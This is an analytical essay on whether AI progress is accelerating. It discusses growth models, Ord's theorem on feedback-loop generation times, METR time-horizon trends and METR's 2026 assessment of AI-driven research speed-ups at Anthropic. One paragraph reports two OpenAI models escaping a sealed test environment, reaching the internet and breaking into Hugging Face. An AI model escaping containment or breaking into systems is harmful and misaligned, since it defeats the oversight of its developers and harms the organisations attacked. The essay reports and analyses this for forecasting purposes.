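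Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If the steps that take nine-tenths of a process's time become instantaneous and the rest stay the same, the whole process is only ten times faster. Faster chips need mines, factories and power stations as well as designs, and machine researchers can't make the concrete for those buildings set a thousand times faster.

However, the singularity hypothesis Thorstad is attacking is very strong. It requires machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings. He accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A special doubling might need no more than that, so the next doubling could be special even if Thorstad is right about the singularity hypothesis.

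### Labour that money can buy

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask the same question about the whole economy in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output rises at least 30 per cent above its previous peak. At 30 per cent a year, output would double in 2.6 years, compared with 19 years for the latest doubling.

Erdil and Besiroglu discuss a version of the historical argument. Electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers all changed how people live, yet output per person in rich countries kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. They accept this as a good reason to doubt that any new technology, such as fusion power, will speed up growth, but they make an exception for AI that can do most or all jobs. A society can invest its output in more machines, buildings and power stations, but it cannot buy more workers in the same way. AI that could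 replace workers would remove that limit on growth, which none of the earlier technologies did.

Growth would then speed up as it did in Roodman's toy economy, where doubling every input except technology doubled output, and better technology raised it further. This would restore the loop Kremer described, in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people, but with machines in place of the additional people. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth becomes hyperbolic even if doubling all the inputs that money can buy raises output by only about 60 per cent with technology held fixed.

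Their second argument doesn't require better technology. They assume the human brain performs 10^15 calculations a second, which implies a cost of about $15,000 for each machine worker at 2023 prices. If society invested a fifth of its output, the number of machine workers could grow fast enough for output to rise by 30 per cent a year. But if the brain performs ten times as many calculations, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices.

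They also consider AI that leaves a tenth of all tasks to people. Even if those tasks are a severe bottleneck, output could grow about 32-fold. That would be growth of 41 per cent a year if it took ten years, but only 4.4 per cent if it took eighty, so the annual rate depends mostly on how quickly automation spreads.

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and estimate how likely each is to prevent explosive growth. The table gives six of them.

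| Objection | Their reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Most countries would have to resist large economic and military incentives for decades | 10 to 33% |
| Land, energy or equipment runs short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land nearly a hundredfold | 10 to 33% |
| Automation takes many decades | The last tasks that machines take over raise output most, so growth would be fast near the end | 10 to 33% |
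| AI is too unreliable to work without supervision | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | 10 to 33% |
| Customers prefer services from people | Such services would have to be a very large part of the economy | 1 to 10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | 1 to 10% |

To assess the objection about shortages, they began with the historical record. Growth has become about thirty times faster since the farming era, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared in that time. A variant of Laplace's rule then gives a 40 per cent chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up by another factor of ten. They lowered this figure after looking at land, energy and equipment in detail.

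If all nine objections were independent, and each had a chance of success in the middle of its range, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about three in four. Erdil and Besiroglu are more optimistic about growth than this implies because they think the objections tend to fail together. Machines clever enough to get round one bottleneck would probably get round others. They conclude that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which they define as a chance of 33 to 66 per cent.

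That is a reasonable range for a question with so little evidence. They concede that nobody has tested the growth models they use under these conditions. In a survey that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites, AI researchers gave a lower figure for a faster change, a median 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

### Better software on the same chips

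Machines might avoid the delays of building factories by improving software instead. The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation in 1995 that many researchers now apply to this case. If A is the level of technology and L the amount of research labour, then

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where δ (delta) is a constant. While L is fixed, growth is slower than exponential. Now let A be the efficiency of AI software and let AI do the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. The amount of labour becomes C · A, and the equation becomes

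dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Growth is hyperbolic if λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research doubles. For chips, the eighteen-fold fall in productivity implies a ratio of about 5.

The ratio for AI software seems to be much lower. Tadepalli (2026) estimates it at 1.07 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If AI did all the research and its copies never duplicated each other's work, a ratio of 1.07 would make each doubling of efficiency about 4 per cent shorter than the last. At 2.52, each doubling would be about a third shorter than the last, and at 0.45 it would take more than twice as long.

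Tadepalli adds a second condition, that machines take over a growing share of research tasks quickly enough. More copies of a weak researcher cannot always replace a strong one. He doubts, for example, that any number of first-year computing students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He estimates the returns for this second condition at 3.45, but the interval, from 0.60 to 8.22, again includes values below 1.

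Progress accelerated without limit in 49 per cent of his simulations. This happened in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of about ten, so the 49 per cent mostly reflects uncertainty about that number. The model leaves out the computing power that companies need to train new systems and run experiments, and a shortage for either purpose could stop the acceleration that the model allows.

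### Ord's theorem about generation time

All these models treat improvement as continuous. Most of them reduce to the equation

dA/dt = k · A^r

where A is now any measure of an AI system's ability and k is a constant. This is the equation that Roodman fitted to world output, with r in place of 1 + B, so growth is exponential if r is 1 and hyperbolic if r is above 1. It has no setting for growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite on every date.

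Ord shows that this is peculiar to the formula. Replacing A^r with A · log A gives double exponential growth, which Kurzweil had preferred for the same reason. But only a narrow range of continuous equations behaves this way, and if real feedback loops were continuous, Ord would have treated the case as a curiosity.

They are not. An AI system can't help to design its successor's successor until somebody has built the successor. Ord calls the time that a feedback loop takes to go round once its generation time. Write T1, T2, T3 and so on for the lengths of successive generations. His theorem is that ability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

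1. The sum T1 + T2 + T3 + ... is finite.
2. Ability grows beyond every limit as the generations continue.

If the sum is infinite, only finitely many generations occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date. If the sum is finite, infinitely many generations occur before some date, and together they raise ability above every finite level by then.

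Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 ... years do not shrink fast enough for a singularity, because their sum has no limit. Generation times of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 ... years add up to about 1.64 years, so a singularity is possible even if each generation adds only one unit of ability.

The next table compares two imaginary AI projects that both start with an ability of 1. In the first project, every generation takes a year, and ability doubles once in the first generation, twice in the second, four times in the third and so on. In the second project, ability doubles once in every generation, but each generation takes half as long as the one before.

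| Generation | Average doubling time, both projects | Fixed generation time: date finished | Fixed generation time: ability | Halving generation time: date finished | Halving generation time: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | Year 1 | 2 | Year 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 months | Year 2 | 8 | Year 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 months | Year 3 | 128 | Year 1.75 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 weeks | Year 4 | 32,768 | Year 1.875 | 16 |
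| 5 | 3 weeks | Year 5 | about 2.1 billion | Year 1.94 | 32 |

The doubling time shrinks towards zero in both projects. In the first, it falls below a day in the tenth generation, but each generation takes a year, so ability is always finite. In the second, ability improves far less in each generation but still becomes infinite at the end of year 2.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but such changes improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out. Designing a better way to train a large model takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. AI may cut these times a great deal, but each probably has a minimum.

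He also warns against reading too much into a few measurements. Suppose that some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but would never become infinite. No finite stretch of data can show whether a singularity lies ahead, because the theorem depends on all the generations still to come. If λ/β stays above 1 for a few years, that is some evidence for an explosion, but the ratio could change later.

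### Fast growth that stays finite

The next doubling could still be unusual even if growth never becomes infinite. Ord describes a plausible course in four phases. Ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human researchers. As AI does more of the research, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Eventually, ability levels off at a ceiling.

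In the first and third phases, the doubling time is constant, so observers could correctly apply the historical argument to their own curve. But an observer at the end of the first phase would be wrong to expect the next doubling to take as long as the last. The pattern resembles Hanson's growth modes, except that Ord gives a mechanism for the change from one mode to the next and does not try to date it from earlier changes.

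Even a simple change of pace could be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, the world would get ten years of progress every year, although the curve would have the same shape as before. A technology that had doubled once a year would double ten times a year, growing about a thousandfold. People would have a tenth of the time to adapt to each doubling, and parliaments, courts and schools would not speed up to match.

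Solomonoff worried about this in 1985. He asked readers to imagine the major advances of the previous hundred years, including relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers, arriving in a single year. He expected changes on that scale from a research community a hundred times larger than the human one.

Whether anything like this happens depends mainly on how far generation times can fall and whether machine research grows faster than ideas become harder to find. Records of growth under human researchers give almost no evidence about the first and only indirect evidence about the second. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

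## What the measured trends in AI show, 2025 and 2026

The doubling time that people now quote most often for AI measures growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, proposed the measure of length, called the 50 per cent time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

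METR timed experts on software and research tasks that took them anywhere from one second to 16 hours. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs for a task, the chance that the model completes it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also tracks an 80 per cent horizon, which is a quarter of h if b is 1.

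A model's horizon measures how hard a task it can do, using the time the task takes a human. It is sometimes mistaken for the time a model can keep working, but a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR needed such a scale because models soon learn to ace any ordinary test, so no single test gives a long trend. Using human time let METR put GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same graph as models that write complex programs.

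### How fast the horizon doubles

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and reported a doubling time of 89 days for data since 2024. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a doubling time of roughly four months.

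These figures cover different periods and are based on different tasks. For the period since 2024, METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days, and its new tasks gave 89 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. This widened the measured gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 by between one and two doublings, although the models had not changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and therefore a slightly different trend.

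Still, 109 days on the old tasks is about half of 207, so the horizon has very likely grown faster since 2024 than it did on average since 2019. This is less certain outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warned that AI ability varies greatly between types of task, and extended the measure to self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, though often with poorer data.

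According to Globaia, the horizon grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. That is nearly 15 doublings in about seven years. The number of scientific journals took more than two centuries to double that many times.

METR considers its estimates of a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model fails half the time, unreliable above 16 hours because its tasks are too short. A February 2026 progress report noted that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). A reliable estimate requires many tasks that the model fails. Once a model completes almost all the tasks, the estimate depends on a few of the longest, and one more success or failure can move it by hours. The best models therefore reached the limit of what METR could reliably measure when forecasters most wanted to know whether the doubling time was still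 falling.

### From 16 hours to a working month

Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) reports that a doubling time of seven months implied in 2025 that by about 2030 models would manage tasks lasting a working month, which METR's Megan Kinniment put at about 167 hours.

Starting from 16 hours, the horizon must grow by a factor of 10.4, which takes 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months if each doubling takes four months. The table gives the same calculation for other task lengths and the other two doubling times.

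| Length of task | Doublings from 16 hours | Time needed, doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 47 months |

With a four-month doubling time, the horizon's percentage growth rate is the same at the end of those 14 months as at the beginning. In the 14 months before them, the horizon would have grown by the same factor of 10.4, from about an hour and a half to 16 hours.

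Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) is consistent with this. Altman expected an immense rate of discovery by 2035, perhaps with high-energy physics solved one year and space colonisation begun the next, but thought living through it would feel "impressive but manageable". He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit". On that view, no doubling is special, even though each is transformative. Kinniment was less relaxed, and thought that even growth well short of a singularity could severely strain the world's ability to adapt.

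The doubling that brings month-long tasks will be special only if something changes when tasks reach that length. The time people spend supervising AI is a better candidate for a threshold than the calendar month.

Suppose someone needs half an hour to describe a task and check the result, and does the whole task by hand if the model has failed. On METR's curve with b at 1, the average time saved on a task of t hours, before subtracting that half hour, is

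t · p(t) = t · h / (t + h)

This is always less than h. A model with a horizon under half an hour therefore never saves enough time on any task to make up for the half hour, while a model with a horizon of several hours saves many times that much. This is a real threshold, because the half hour depends on people's working habits and not on the growth curve. Models are already well past it, since OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the 2025 paper. Above the threshold, the savings on long tasks rise smoothly with h, with no jump at 167 hours. The calculation assumes that checking takes a fixed time, but a month of work surely takes longer to check than an afternoon's.

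Smooth growth can also look abrupt to someone who cares about one kind of task. Tom's Hardware reported Anthropic's claim that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its hardest, least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months before. A manager who needed the work to be right three times in four could not have relied on the model at the start of those six months but could have by the end. With b at 1 and a doubling every four months, success would have risen only to about 50 per cent, so either progress was unusually fast on these tasks or success on them falls more steeply with length. The figures are Anthropic's own and unaudited, and the company had just filed to go public.

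A more alarming candidate came in July 2026. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) recounts that two OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Days after OpenAI disclosed this, Altman said we're "in the singularity". An attack like that fails if any of its many steps fails, so it could become possible suddenly as models get steadily more reliable. But we can't tell from one incident at what horizon such attacks become possible, or whether the horizon is the right thing to measure.

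### One change of pace, or many

The research group Epoch AI keeps a second record that doesn't depend on METR's longest tasks. Its Capabilities Index combines results from more than 40 tests, so that new, harder tests can replace those that models have mastered. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The data from before 2023 are very uncertain, however.

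Index points are not equal steps of ability. The essay *General capability* compares them with IQ points because the size of each step depends on the statistical model behind the scale. In Epoch's model, each additional point multiplies the odds of success on any given test question by a constant factor. A straight line on the index therefore means those odds grow exponentially, so the historical argument applies.

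Epoch AI also fitted several curves to four measures of progress, including its own index and METR's horizon, and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023. For those three, a pair of separate straight lines predicted the data better than the other candidates, including a hyperbolic curve. This pattern of steady growth before and after a single change of pace is more like Hanson's growth modes than Roodman's long acceleration. But Epoch's method for detecting a speed-up assumes a single turning point, and Epoch AI acknowledged that real accelerations may be more continuous.

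The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects the acceleration to continue. Its forecasters gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. On that curve, if the next doubling takes four months, all future doublings together take 4/0.1 = 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite.

That is a much milder claim than the mathematical singularity that hardly anyone believes in. A system that could do every task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon but finite abilities. If such a system is possible, the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential. The project also argued that a two-month job requires few skills that a one-month job doesn't, so later doublings should be easier. This is a reason to expect the doubling time to fall, which past trends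 alone could not provide. It is still unclear when that fall would begin, and a long job may need skills that short tasks never test, such as noticing after three weeks that the plan was wrong.

The next few doublings will do little to show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. Starting from a time horizon of 16 hours, the AI Futures curve reaches a working month in 12 months, compared with 13.5 months at a constant four-month doubling time. METR's estimates are too uncertain to show a 1.5-month difference. By a working year, the gap is seven months, which should be visible if anyone has built tasks that long by then.

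Revenue figures show how a doubling time can shrink without any feedback. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The doubling time fell from about seven months to four. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If both companies kept growing at those rates, growth in the total would speed up only until it reached Anthropic's 10-fold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. Hanson's new sector overtakes an old economy in the same way.

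Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September 2026 that AI ability had risen but its rate of improvement had not kept increasing. His later *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* went further, using data from inside OpenAI and Google on how employees use AI. It argued that automatically scored tests favour clearly defined tasks while real work is messy, and that the real tasks AI could handle were much shorter than METR's chart suggested. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied.

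This is better evidence about the usefulness of AI than any benchmark, and it counts against forecasters who read METR's horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI. But it covers only about four months. The strongest evidence of an acceleration comes from Anthropic, and Naam had hardly any data from the company, which had not published comparable figures.

### What the developers reported about themselves

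In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote that looking at Epoch's chart gave him "a sense of vertigo" because he knew something of what lay behind the lines. Henry Adams might have said the same about coal, but unlike Adams, Clark worked at a company that could measure whether its own research was speeding up.

The first measurements of AI's effect on staff productivity were poor. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic later reported that its newest model made staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes this as very unlikely if it meant that AI was as valuable as having all staff do all their work, including meetings, four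 times as fast.

In June Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in the years before AI agents could write it. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic assumptions imply that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's total output. He noted that some of his colleagues disagreed.

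OpenAI has published less about the size of the effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI's claim to be "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal test scores, computing use and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). After allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times.

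A single jump can make a short stretch of a trend look steeper, so it matters whether the rate of progress changed or only the level. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, was 5.8 points above its earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. The weaker Opus 4.7 was almost on the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could show a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models, which only METR and Anthropic had been able to test, rule this out.

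METR's best guess was that AI help accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, mostly through researchers using models as assistants. It was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison.

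Outsiders can't check the most important step because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, defended the removal in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted, saying that publishing the causes would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

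McCandlish had a commercial reason to keep the details private, and Anthropic had a reason to make its progress look fast because it was about to sell shares. But METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company trying to exaggerate its progress would be unlikely to understate it in a public report. The finding is fairly strong evidence that the pace changed at one company, but weaker evidence of what caused the change.

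Anthropic's safety policy defines acceleration as "dramatic" when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its share prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These thresholds matter because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once it reaches them, but research doesn't behave differently at 2.0 times the old pace than at 1.9.

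### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, argues that a doubled pace requires a much larger speed-up of researchers. Let c be the growth rate of computing power for training and s the rate at which better software adds to it, so that capability grows at a rate of c + s. If c doesn't change and the total doubles, software must improve at a rate of 2s + c, which is

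2 + c/s

times as fast as before. If computing power used to contribute between half as much as software and the same amount, the multiple is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, and only labour speeds up, labour must rise 4- to 9-fold for progress to go two to three times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses that labour must rise about 10-fold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about 12-fold. The similarity of these figures gives only limited support to either, because METR considered the polls very weak evidence and Cotra's figure could easily be half or double.

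Cotra warns that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That might not happen, because her calculation also implies that research effort has to keep growing, as it did for computer chips, just to keep progress at twice its old pace.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham modeled whether AI's contribution to AI research could become strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. By September, Cunningham and his co-authors had concluded that this feedback was getting stronger but was not yet self-sustaining. METR's later findings at Anthropic are compatible with that conclusion, because feedback can double the pace of research without being strong enough to keep raising it.

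Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had expected. He changed his view of the second only slightly. A doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop extra labour from helping at all, but the shortage could still limit its contribution later. He also raised his estimate of the third link slightly, because some recent progress seems to have come from problems being easier than expected.

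The dates when new models finished training give a rough idea of how fast the loop is running. According to The Indian Express, three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. These gaps of a month or two are not Ord's generation times, because work on a model usually begins well before the previous one is finished, so they don't show whether the full cycle has shortened too.

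Davidson mainly asks whether the loop would speed up on a fixed stock of chips. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the period METR studied, though that growth did not cause the faster progress. A year of faster progress with a growing stock of chips can't show what the same models would achieve with the chips they already had.
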